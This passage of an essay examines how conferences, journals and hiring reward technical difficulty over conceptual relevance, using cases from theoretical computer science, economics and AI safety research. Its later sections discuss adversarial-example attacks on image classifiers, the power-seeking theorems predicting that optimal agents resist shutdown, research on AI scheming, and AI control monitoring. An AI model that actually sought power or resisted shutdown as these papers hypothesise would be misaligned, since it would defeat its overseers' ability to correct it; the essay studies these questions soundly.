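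In 2008, Jonathan Katz asked in a comment on the post what evidence showed that technical papers had an easier time. Vadhan replied that the signers had no statistics, only impressions from attending conferences, writing papers and serving on committees. He added that they wanted to make people think about the issue and were not calling for an official change of policy.

The discussion turned to the famous paper in which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldreich recalled that conferences had rejected it three times for no good reason, although the first version already had the basic concepts. Beame remembered the rejected versions as containing less, and thought that an important part of the definition came later. A pseudonymous commenter called Kirk pointed out that conferences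 had also repeatedly rejected a far greater number of bad ideas that never got better.

Henry Cohn doubted that experts dismiss important ideas as obvious, since they spend so much time explaining those ideas to students. But he agreed with the complaint that simplicity is undervalued. He thought too many people treat overcoming technical difficulty as a badge of honour when it is only a necessary evil. He would have dropped the talk of concepts and campaigned only for simplicity, which would have been easier to act on because reviewers are more likely to agree about simplicity than about importance.

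### Whether concepts are easier to fake

Kirk also raised the most serious objection to the statement. He argued that program committees know how to judge proofs but cannot tell whether a result will surprise economists or physicists. If they reward conceptual claims anyway, he said, conferences will start to resemble grant competitions, in which the boldest and least supported promises win. He also described a way to cheat. A researcher takes a hard problem that many people's work has made respected, changes it so that it sounds the same but no longer contains the hard part, solves it easily, and calls this a conceptual advance.

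Another commenter doubted, much as Akerlof does, that reviewers could agree on which ideas matter. Another post on Computational Complexity (2008) conceded that strong technical papers are much easier to recognize than strong conceptual ones. It added that only time can show which ideas are great, while conferences must choose papers by a deadline.

Michael Mitzenmacher replied that a conceptual paper can still contain mathematics and evidence. The concept would be the reason for accepting it, and the rest would have to support the concept. A committee could still reject an unsupported promise, which removes the worst of Kirk's fears. Greg Kuperberg added that authors can also fake difficulty by writing long papers that make their results look hard.

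Kuperberg's point can be taken further. A proof shows that a theorem is true, but the claim that the theorem matters appears in the introduction, in ordinary words and without proof. The sepsis theorist can write that hospitals urgently need such guarantees as easily as any conceptual author can promise a revolution. A committee that insists on difficulty makes these claims harder to submit, which keeps out people who can't prove anything but doesn't make the claims more likely to be true.

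Kirk is right, however, that theorists are poorly placed to judge what economists need. One possible answer, from Wagstaff's article, is for venues to invite short comments from experts in the field that an application is meant for, provided they had no part in the research. A hospital statistician could have written a one-paragraph comment on the sepsis theorem. Getting such comments would take little effort for the few papers that claim an immediate use, but the comments would help less with a concept meant for other theorists.

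Some commenters thought the real cause was a shortage of conference places. One of them, Piotr, argued that technical papers are a safe choice because their value is immediately clear, while most new models lead nowhere and a few become classics. Submissions to STOC and FOCS had risen sharply over the previous decade, but the number of accepted papers had not, so committees had become cautious. Aaronson agreed and suggested accepting 100 or 120 papers instead of about 80. Vadhan objected that a larger programme would keep people in talks on their own speciality. STOC grew a little, to 100 papers in 2013 and 93 in 2015, but submissions grew too, and the acceptance rate rose only from 25% to 27 or 28%.

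### Venues with different rules

Founding a new venue avoids the fight over places at existing ones. In *The Two-Conference Solution*, Aaronson mocked that fight as a war between "Technicians" and "Conceptualists" over the same tiny piece of land, the list of accepted papers. In January 2010, theorists met in Beijing for the first Innovations in Computer Science, renamed Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS) two years later. In its call for papers, ITCS asks for a strong conceptual message and welcomes new models, new lines of inquiry and new uses of known techniques.

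One of the best-known ITCS papers is *Fairness Through Awareness*, which Cynthia Dwork, who had chaired the STOC 2008 committee, presented with colleagues in 2012. It proposed that a fair classifier should treat similar people similarly and worked out what this requires mathematically. Much of the later research on algorithmic fairness built on this definition. The same conference also published a technically demanding paper on computing with encrypted data, so its rule did not exclude difficult mathematics. ITCS is now established, but theorists still generally send what they consider their strongest results to STOC and FOCS.

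The Symposium on Simplicity in Algorithms goes further. It has met alongside SODA, the main conference on algorithms, since 2018, and it publishes simpler algorithms and simpler proofs. A paper can qualify by proving a known theorem more clearly, which is the kind of work that Beame said committees undervalued. Authors no longer have to invent a tiny improvement to get such a proof published. But SODA reviewers can also politely reject the paper by recommending the symposium instead, so the new venue could make simple work easier to publish without making it more prestigious.

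*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, changed the rule about novelty. Its reviewers decide whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. Authors don't have to present a new method or beat the best existing results. The note on refitting and the report from the second hospital would both have a good chance of acceptance there.

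The sepsis theorem would also have a good chance of acceptance at TMLR, because it is correct and some readers would like the inequality. TMLR doesn't penalize simple and familiar methods, but requiring only that a paper interest some readers is an even weaker test than the conferences' questions about significance. That is reasonable for a journal that doesn't have to limit how many papers it accepts, since it can publish both papers and let readers decide which to use.

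Prestige is harder to earn at TMLR because acceptance there reveals little about how a paper compares with others. TMLR partly makes up for this by certifying some papers as outstanding, and some of its papers can be presented at NeurIPS. Both arrangements bring back selection among papers, so it matters again what the selectors admire.

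## How hiring and promotion pass the preference on

The note on refitting the sepsis model could appear in TMLR, but its author would also need a job. Committees that admit, hire or promote researchers often count a candidate's papers at selective venues because they don't have time to read everything the applicants have written. If reviewers at those venues favour difficult work, the people who produce it will tend to get the jobs. They then train students, review papers and sit on committees themselves, and many will probably apply the standards that got them hired.

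A habit can also spread this way without anyone preferring it. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models labs that compete on the number of papers they publish. Successful labs produce new labs that copy their methods. More care reduces false results but slows a lab down, so careless methods can spread even if no scientist means to be careless. If theorems help papers through review, the habit of adding them could spread the same way. Students would learn it from their supervisors and might never know it began as a way to please reviewers.

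### How a worse paradigm survives

In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) ask whether a science always abandons its worse theories eventually. The economist Milton Friedman had argued that a lack of experiments only makes this take longer. Akerlof and Michaillat's model has two paradigms, or broad ways of explaining the world, called Better and Worse. In the model, nobody knows which is which, and scientists keep the same paradigm for life and pass it on to all their students.

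In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether a student gets tenure, a permanent academic post. Better candidates tend to do better research, but luck also plays a part, so an unbiased evaluator would deny tenure to a Better candidate with probability α and grant it to a Worse candidate with probability β. The power of the science is 1 − β, the probability that an unbiased evaluator turns a Worse candidate away. They assume that this is greater than α, so Better candidates have the advantage if nobody is biased.

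They then add a bias, ε, toward one's own kind. Evaluators who hold the Better paradigm multiply both α and β by 1 − ε, while those who hold the Worse one multiply both by 1 + ε. The Better paradigm wins from any starting point if

1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

If power is lower than that, it wins only if its initial share of tenured scientists is above

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β) × ε)].

Without bias, the first condition always holds, and Friedman is right.

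Suppose that unbiased evaluators would grant tenure to 60% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones, so α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, and that ε = 0.2. Power is 0.5, which is less than 0.4 + 0.2/1.2 ≈ 0.57, so the starting share matters. The threshold σ* is ½ × [1 − 0.1/(0.9 × 0.2)], or about 22%.

| Share of tenured scientists who hold the Better paradigm | Better candidates who get tenure | Worse candidates who get tenure |
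|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| 22.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 54.0% |

When the Better paradigm has a 10% share, its candidates do better research on average but get tenure less often, because nine times out of ten their evaluator holds the other paradigm. The paradigm's share then falls further. With slightly more power, so that unbiased evaluators turned away 55% of Worse candidates instead of 50%, its share would grow even from 10%.

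The decline in this example is slow. If each tenured scientist trains one candidate every five years, the Better share takes about 70 years to fall from 10% to 5%. Without bias, it would take about 110 years to rise from 10% to 50%. People have plenty of time to change their minds over such periods, but the model doesn't allow them to. Akerlof and Michaillat relax some other assumptions and find that the worse paradigm can still win when committees decide or when Better scientists train more students.

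One of their historical examples is radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer introduced in the United States in 1892. In 1961, statistics from the Cleveland Clinic indicated that it saved no more lives than much less invasive surgery, but it still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease in 1968. A randomized trial confirmed the clinic's finding only in 1981. Senior surgeons had admitted trainees to the profession for their skill at the operation, whether or not patients needed it. This resembles rewarding the sepsis theorist for the proof. But surgeons also trusted their own experience more than statistics, which could have kept the operation in use even without any bias in promotion.

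### From paradigms to formalism

Akerlof and Michaillat say that their model could also describe hiring, grants and journals. Applying it to formalism requires reinterpreting its terms, because formalism isn't a theory about the world. Its two groups would be researchers who choose problems for their relevance and those who choose them for their difficulty. Its measure of power would be evaluators' ability to recognize irrelevant work, which seems to be low.

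The model also assumes that the better group has the advantage under unbiased evaluation. That may be false here, since an evaluator who can see difficulty but not relevance may prefer the difficult work even without bias. Suppose the figures are reversed, so that unbiased evaluators would grant tenure to 60% of researchers who choose difficult problems and 50% of those who choose relevant ones. With the same bias as before, the share of tenured posts held by researchers who choose relevant problems grows only if it already exceeds 73%, and with no bias it always shrinks.

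More powerful tests might help. In a plain-language summary of the model in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, Michaillat welcomes randomized trials and large administrative data sets as ways to increase power in economics. However, Akerlof has argued that economists already neglect important questions that such techniques can't answer. Better tests could settle some disputes but draw researchers even further away from those questions.

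### The top five journals

Economics has the clearest figures on how much publication venue matters for careers. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) studied the job histories of economists at the top 35 US departments who were on the tenure track, meaning in posts that lead to a tenure decision. They found that papers in the five leading journals strongly influence that decision. According to UChicago News' *Pressure to publish in top journals stifles creativity in economic research*, two such papers are associated with a 260% higher rate of getting tenure in a given year, and three with a 370% higher rate. Someone whose chance would otherwise be 5% a year would have an 18% chance with two papers and a 23.5% chance with three.

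Economists with three papers in the top five economics journals may also be better economists, whom departments would have promoted anyway. But Heckman and Moktan found that a substantial share of influential papers appear in other journals, so a committee that counts only the top five will miss good work. They think the practice rewards careerism over creativity, because it gives economists a reason to tailor their papers to particular editors. Moktan told UChicago News that even in casual conversation, colleagues ask how many "top fives" somebody has.

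These figures show that the five journals have great influence over careers, but not that the journals prefer formalism. Hiring and promoting people by counting their papers in these journals passes on whatever the journals reward, so if they rewarded plain prose, the next generation of professors would write that way.

### Conference papers and jobs in machine learning

The evidence on doctoral admissions in machine learning is personal testimony. In *We Are Over-Indexing on Paper Acceptance*, machine learning researcher Colin Raffel describes his first year on a graduate admissions committee at the University of North Carolina, where many applicants had already published several papers at leading venues. He thinks the field relies too heavily on paper acceptance, but his account doesn't show how much publications help applicants get in.

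*ICLR Points* (Luo, 2025) measures the publication records of 57 doctoral students and postdocs who gave faculty job talks at a leading US computer science department in 2024 and 2025. Its unit, the ICLR point, is the average effort behind a paper at a top machine learning conference. It estimates effort by dividing the number of faculty in each area by the number of papers, assuming that people in all areas work equally hard. An algorithms paper comes to about 3 points and a programming languages paper to about 5.

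The candidates averaged around 7.5 points from first-author papers, equivalent to seven or eight machine learning papers or two and a half algorithms papers. Everyone in the sample had already received an invitation, so the average doesn't show how much their papers helped them get one. *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026), a critique of software engineering research, says that a good academic interview requires "10 good papers" and that industry expects as much. This claim is also testimony, and it concerns a neighbouring field.

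The number of papers a candidate needs probably rises as people publish more. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) estimates that AI faculty publish over 4.5 papers per person a year, about double the rate a decade earlier. Some of the increase may come from larger groups of students and co-authors, but a candidate with three papers will still look weaker than one with eight.

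Counting papers does not always favour theorists. Luo used the list of conferences behind CSRankings, a popular ranking of departments. The list leaves out COLT, the main conference on learning theory, so one of the 57 candidates earned no points for several papers published there.

The strongest evidence is about industry jobs. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied whether having a paper accepted at ICLR helped people move to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. They used data on about 18,000 authors who first submitted to the conference between 2017 and 2020, and excluded those who already worked at these companies. To make accepted and rejected authors comparable, the economists gave more weight to rejected authors whose review scores, backgrounds and job histories resembled those of accepted ones.

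Having a paper accepted raised the probability of working at one of the six firms by 2.9 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. Among students and postdocs, the gain reached 9.4 points after three years. Acceptance may depend a lot on luck. Miserocchi and colleagues cite the 2014 NIPS experiment, in which a second group of reviewers rejected about 60% of the papers that the first group had accepted.

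The gain may not come entirely from acceptance itself. Even after the weighting, accepted papers had average review scores 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so some of them may have been better papers. Meeting recruiters at the conference also seems to help a little. Accepted students and postdocs were about 1 percentage point more likely to join one of that year's smaller sponsors, but no more likely to join firms that sponsored the conference in other years. The study is a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its job records end in 2023.

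Industry hiring could weaken the feedback described above, because people who leave universities usually stop training doctoral students. In the same study, researchers who moved to the six firms published about 57% fewer papers five years later than those who took tenure-track posts. The share of people working at one of the six firms three years after finishing their doctorates rose from 5% for 2005 graduates to 11% for 2020 graduates, while the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%. If firms hire many of the people who do best at conferences, universities will pass on those people's tastes less reliably than the model implies.

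### The case for counting papers

Committees could ignore publication counts and judge the importance of the work instead, but that would make patronage easier. A professor can exaggerate the importance of a former student's work, but not the number of ICLR papers the student has published. A student with eight ICLR papers has also received favourable reviews from perhaps 20 or 30 reviewers, who weren't supposed to know whose work they were reading.

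Michaillat argues that scientists may favour people who share their beliefs, including when they write letters of recommendation and make hiring decisions. Anonymous review makes it harder for reviewers to favour a friend, but they can still favour a familiar kind of work. Judging candidates by how many papers they have published therefore protects outsiders better from patronage than from a shared taste for formalism.

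Some evidence suggests that a public record helps people whom private judgement might overlook. Miserocchi and colleagues found that ICLR acceptance made female students and postdocs about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track post one to two years later, while men saw no such gain. They suggest another possible explanation for the women's gain, which is that universities were already trying to hire more women.

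A publication count is useful to hiring and promotion committees only while papers take effort to produce. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) reports that a coding agent can produce a plausible workshop submission in a few hours when given a few papers and an outline of the research process. Committees may respond by counting only papers at the most selective venues, which would make them depend even more on what reviewers there happen to like.

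*SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* describes a more drastic remedy, Brian Randell's proposal to let each researcher submit only a very small number of research articles per decade. Committees would have fewer articles to count and more time to read them. But a researcher with three submissions left might be especially reluctant to risk one on a two-page note.

### Careers in alignment

Alignment researchers compete for the same university and industry jobs, and for fellowships and grants. There is little evidence on how much papers count when they apply. The six firms in the ICLR study include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Published selection criteria wouldn't settle the question either, because a fellowship could advertise for good judgement and then shortlist applicants by their publication records.

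The founders of a planned journal for alignment research have complained that workshops "do not provide formal publications for career progression". They also want the journal to help funders recognize the best results. They have an interest in finding existing venues inadequate, but if they are right, an author whose work best suits a workshop may have to rewrite it for a conference to get any credit from an employer.

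Grants may shape a small field faster than tenure decisions do in a large one. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, each candidate meets an evaluator chosen at random from the whole field. If a single funder evaluated everyone instead, other researchers' views would not affect who gets support. With the numbers in the table above, a funder who held the Better paradigm would support 68% of Better candidates and 40% of Worse ones. A funder who held the Worse paradigm would support 52% of Better candidates and 60% of Worse ones. Such a funder could make theorems fashionable within a few rounds of grants, and could end the fashion as quickly if it changed its mind.

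## What academic venues reward in safety and alignment research

Funders and employers who judge alignment researchers by their papers are relying on what conferences accept, and much safety research goes to general machine learning conferences. Two of the best-known theorems in the area appeared at these conferences, one giving image classifiers a guarantee against small changes to a picture and the other concerning AI agents that seek power. The main objections to both, which in the second case come from the theorem's lead author, are about whether they apply to anything real, not about their proofs.

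### A guarantee against small changes

Small, carefully chosen changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, even though the two versions look identical to a human. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and have proposed many defences against them, but other researchers kept breaking those defences. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 defences that were weaker than their inventors had reported.

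A proof could end this cycle, because no later attack can break a correct theorem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), published at ICML, proved a stronger guarantee for randomized smoothing, a method others had introduced. The method works with any classifier. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and returns the classifier's most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

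Let pA be the probability that the classifier gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the second most common one. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the method's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326. To get the size of a change, one squares the change in each pixel value, adds the squares and takes the square root. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the guarantee covers every change smaller than

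R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two possible answers. Changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The classifier gives its usual answer on 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 1% all lies in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 2.326 × 0.5 ≈ 1.16. Only a longer shift puts more than half of the cloud behind the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve on R without knowing more about the classifier, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same pA and pB would give a different answer.

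The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for neural networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, where no other kind of certified defence had proved feasible. One version classified 57% of the test pictures correctly. For 37% of all the test pictures, it also guaranteed that no change smaller than 1.0 would make the answer wrong.

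However, a radius of 1.16 is small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them moves each by less than one step. A black sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels of a mid-grey surface is a change of about 17, fifteen times the radius.

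More computing power would not close that gap. If the classifier gives the same answer on 100,000 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of only 1.9. Covering the sticker with that pA would require a σ of about 4.5, several times the whole range from black to white, and the noise would hide most of the photograph.

### Who would attack this way

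Seven months before Cohen and colleagues released their paper, Gilmer and colleagues questioned the problem it solves. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences, and in nearly all of them the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may change it only by a small, fixed amount. They could not find a real product or service whose attackers would have to make their changes unnoticeable, and they concluded that these papers mostly studied "abstract, toy games".

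The papers' most common example was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream boxing matches do need to fool software that recognizes copyrighted video, but they can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will accept a worse picture.

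Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they increase the error rate on unaltered pictures. In Cohen and colleagues' results, the version that did best at a radius of 0.5 was wrong on 33% of these pictures, and the version that did best at a radius of 3.0 was wrong on 56%. An attacker who submitted them at random would need about three tries on average to fool the first version and fewer than two to fool the second.

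Gilmer and colleagues recount that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy meant the small-change rule to define a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best defences optimized the score directly and did not seem to carry over. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for a classifier of handwritten digits by drawing randomly angled lines across the digits, and typically needed six tries to fool it. They think the number of papers on the problem shows how much easier follow-up research becomes once a field has quantifiable rules.

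Akerlof's account of why committees agree on precision more easily than on importance may also apply to reviewers of safety and alignment research. A reviewer can see that one defence scores 49% and another 45%, but would need to know how vandals behave to compare two accounts of what one might do to a stop sign.

Goodfellow co-wrote the critique but dissented from parts of it. He thought research on small changes could be useful basic science if it revealed something fundamental about neural networks, and might later help with security. He also objected to judging security by the number of errors, because attackers care more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many systems. A classifier with few errors can still be insecure if anyone can produce them at will.

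Another argument for starting with small changes is that an attacker who can do anything can make small changes too, so a classifier that resists every realistic attack must resist them. But resisting small changes might be the easy part, and the methods that achieve it might be useless against other attacks. Randomized smoothing looks more like a dead end than a first step, at least for stickers, because its guarantee weakens as the changes get larger, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable without further assumptions.

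Later researchers mostly worked within the formula. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that trained classifiers to have larger certified radii, chose σ more cleverly, or replaced the sphere of permitted changes with other shapes. Others proved limits on what smoothing can do. The new shapes cover a wider range of attackers, but none includes a sign lying on the ground. By the standards on conference forms, though, randomized smoothing was a clear success because so many researchers built on it.

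Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, opened a London workshop in March 2026 by arguing that the field already has practical safety tools but mostly fails to use them. His examples included layered defences around a model and measurements of how robustness changes with scale, according to FAR.AI's summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026*. He recommended experimentally confirmed rules of thumb and rigorous testing of whole systems. The summary doesn't mention certified guarantees, and a short account of one talk can't settle whether they have been useful, but Gleave's approach is much closer to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for than to a theorem about a radius.

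### The power-seeking theorem

Some AI researchers expect highly capable agents to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Others reply that this attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and NeurIPS published the paper.

The paper models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that leads, perhaps with some randomness, to another state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a policy specifies an action for each one. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The main theorem is about agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time, so only the states where they end up matter.

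Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. The left branch leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays forever. The right branch leads to a junction from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. If the right branch led to 1,000 end states, the probability would be 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

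The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Its argument can start from any reward function. For example, rewards of 10 for A, 5 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D make going left optimal. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. The 10 goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D, the states on the right branch, in the other 18, so going right is optimal three times as often.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for two sets of long-run outcomes. The result applies when swapping some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, and neither set shares states with any remaining outcome that could be optimal. Then, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments of its values favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an extra outcome that could be optimal, then for some reward functions strictly more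 reassignments favour the larger set. The paper uses "most" reward functions in this sense.

Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead stay forever in either of two other states, most reward functions, in the same sense, make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in Pac-Man where going left gets the player killed. Going right leaves thousands of other outcomes open, so it is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

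Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s, they write it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s itself, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and the average is over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. If rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state that leads only to A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. (It matches the earlier probability only by coincidence.) So going right is both usually optimal and the choice that gives the agent more power.

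The theorem counts every reassignment of the rewards equally, but designers choose rewards deliberately. If they want an agent to switch itself off when it has finished, they can give shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0. This makes shutdown optimal without contradicting the theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments. They still expected the main conclusions to apply more widely, and wrote that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

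The theorem supports the paper's formal claims, so it is not spurious in Lipton and Steinhardt's sense. It also gave a more precise form to the vague argument that agents will resist shutdown. Readers can now see that part of the argument is about counting outcomes, and can ask whether real training resembles choosing a reward at random.

### Turner's second thoughts

In September 2021, before the conference took place, Turner told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that maximizing an objective seemed an unnatural way to think about the properties people want from advanced AI. He later wrote that he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work, and that he sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both of his papers on it. He also said that someone had warned him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided, and that he had made a serious error by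 ignoring the warning.

He objects that the theorem treats maximizing the reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training, strengthening whatever it was doing when the reward arrived. The trained network may never represent the reward function, let alone maximize it.

Turner's example is a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. Countless reward functions match the training rewards but differ in other mazes, for example by rewarding the network for reaching the bottom left square. If training picked one of these at random, the network would rarely look for cheese or go to the top right in a new maze. Instead, it tended to go to the top right and then look for cheese nearby. Turner had predicted roughly this from his informal idea that training strengthens habits.

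A researcher who had tried to extend the power-seeking theorems to trained agents replied to Turner that informal words like "motivation" make claims too vague to check, whereas people can at least find out that a formal claim is wrong. Turner answered that a prediction can be graded even if the reasoning behind it is informal. The theorems partly support both positions. Their definitions made the faulty assumption easy to identify, but it took a trained network to show that it was faulty.

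According to Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, a footnote in a later version warns that the paper assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This assumption is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes not. Turner has said that he remains proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within its scope.

### What the follow-up repaired

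*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, the sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022. Its results no longer require agents to be optimal or to see everything in their environment. They instead require the agents' decision-making process to be retargetable, which means roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to many others.

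The four end states show why optimality was unnecessary. A mediocre agent might usually pick an end state with a high reward but sometimes settle for a worse one. If it looks only at the rewards and ignores the names of the states, it picks each state equally often across all 24 assignments of rewards to states, so it ends up on the right branch three quarters of the time. The same is true of an agent that chooses at random among the rewards above some level, and even of one that always picks the worst.

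This fixes the most obvious problem, since nobody trains perfectly optimal agents. Turner thought the sequel, unlike the original, had a chance of applying to realistic agents. But someone still has to show that training is retargetable in the required way. Suppose developers train a network to stop whenever a person tells it to, and it still does so after further training on almost any reward. Changing the reward would then do little to redirect the network, and counting end states would be of little use for predicting its behaviour.

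It is hard to say what role publication incentives played here. Turner may have started with optimal policies because it is much easier to prove things about them than about trained networks, which would be true even if there were no conferences. The papers NeurIPS accepted addressed an important question, and there is no evidence that its reviewers would have preferred a less relevant theorem. But the assumption Turner came to regret is not a mistake that reviewers would find by checking a proof.

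### From theorems to benchmarks

Conferences may since have become less interested in theorems about alignment. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, written by the organizers of the alignment conference ILIAD, says that safety work at machine learning conferences and in industry now leans heavily towards near-term concerns and ideas that can be tested experimentally, and that abstract mathematical and long-term research still lacks a good home in academia. The founders of the planned alignment journal go further, saying machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities at the expense of conceptual understanding.

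These two sources are not independent, because the journal's founders also helped run ILIAD's proceedings. Both groups are also building venues for work they think conferences neglect, and neither gives counts of accepted and rejected papers. Still, they know the field well, and the ILIAD organizers concede that the change is partly for good reasons, because researchers now have capable models that can guide theory and allow very useful tests.

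If they are right, the complaint that conferences reward formalism may be out of date for alignment, but reviewers may still prefer results that are easy to check. A benchmark, a standard test that gives each method a score, reassures reviewers in some of the same ways as a proof, because they can see whether a score went up without deciding whether the test measures anything important. The preference for precise work that Akerlof describes covers both proofs and benchmarks. Randomized smoothing offered both, with a theorem and a table of the best certified scores on ImageNet.

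Numerical scores seem to have appealed to researchers well before the recent boom in language models. Most of the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticized contained no theorem and reported how often a classifier stayed correct when its inputs were changed slightly. Researchers kept writing such papers without a realistic attacker in mind. So benchmarks may have become more common as models became easier to test, rather than replacing theorems.

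Experiments may instead have gained ground because they are more relevant. Studying a single network in a maze revealed more about Turner's assumption than another theorem about optimal policies would have. To separate the two explanations, someone could ask practitioners to rate how useful safety papers are without telling them which ones conferences accepted. Reviewers are rewarding ease of checking if they favour high scores on tests that practitioners consider pointless, but the change is an improvement if they mostly favour experiments that practitioners find useful.

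Experiments on an important subject can still use flawed methods. At the London workshop, Christopher Summerfield of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute compared current research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. He argued that the scheming research may mislead because its methods are circular, FAR.AI reports. A reviewer could confirm every number in such a study without noticing the circularity, much like a reviewer who checks every line of Turner's proof but misses the problem with rewards.

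AI companies have different priorities from conferences. Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 that his team mainly struggles to put known ideas into practice. A change that makes a model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else, such as following instructions. The team therefore increasingly needs people who will get an obvious improvement working, rather than those who want to find the ideal one and write a paper about it.

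When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped most, Shah named the AI control work by Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. His team had always planned to monitor its AI systems. Redwood contributed a distinction between trusted and untrusted models, and a way to compare monitoring schemes by how safe and how useful they are. The work looks like what the theoretical computer scientists of 2008 called a conceptual contribution, since it is easy to explain and changed how people saw the problem. Including a way to evaluate schemes probably also made it easier for a company to adopt.

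### Shah's criteria, and a theorem about world models

Shah knows both sides of this, because he was also a co-author of the original power-seeking paper. At the London workshop in March 2026, he argued that many theoretical proposals have little connection to how people train and deploy modern systems. As FAR.AI summarizes his talk, theory has the most impact when it:

- explores topics that practitioners care about
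- produces testable predictions
- offers concrete solutions
- accounts for practical requirements, such as computing costs and how hard something is to implement

Randomized smoothing does well on most of this list. It is a concrete method with a guarantee that is easy to test, and it works with large networks, although classifying many noisy copies of each picture takes a lot of computation. It does less well on the first item if "practitioners" means people who defend real systems. The power-seeking theorem does better on that item, because many people care about whether AI systems will resist shutdown, but it offers no way to prevent such resistance, and its predictions are about agents that nobody has built.

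Theorists who worry about future systems could reject the first criterion because practitioners care most about the models they are training now. Altair, for example, thinks the dangerous agents don't exist yet. The strength of this objection depends partly on how likely catastrophic misalignment is. Shah considers it plausible but told Wiblin that no existing argument is strong enough to make him expect it by default. He also thinks researchers can study many of the underlying difficulties on current systems. Someone who expects the problems to appear suddenly in much more powerful systems has more reason to support theory that today's practitioners can't use.

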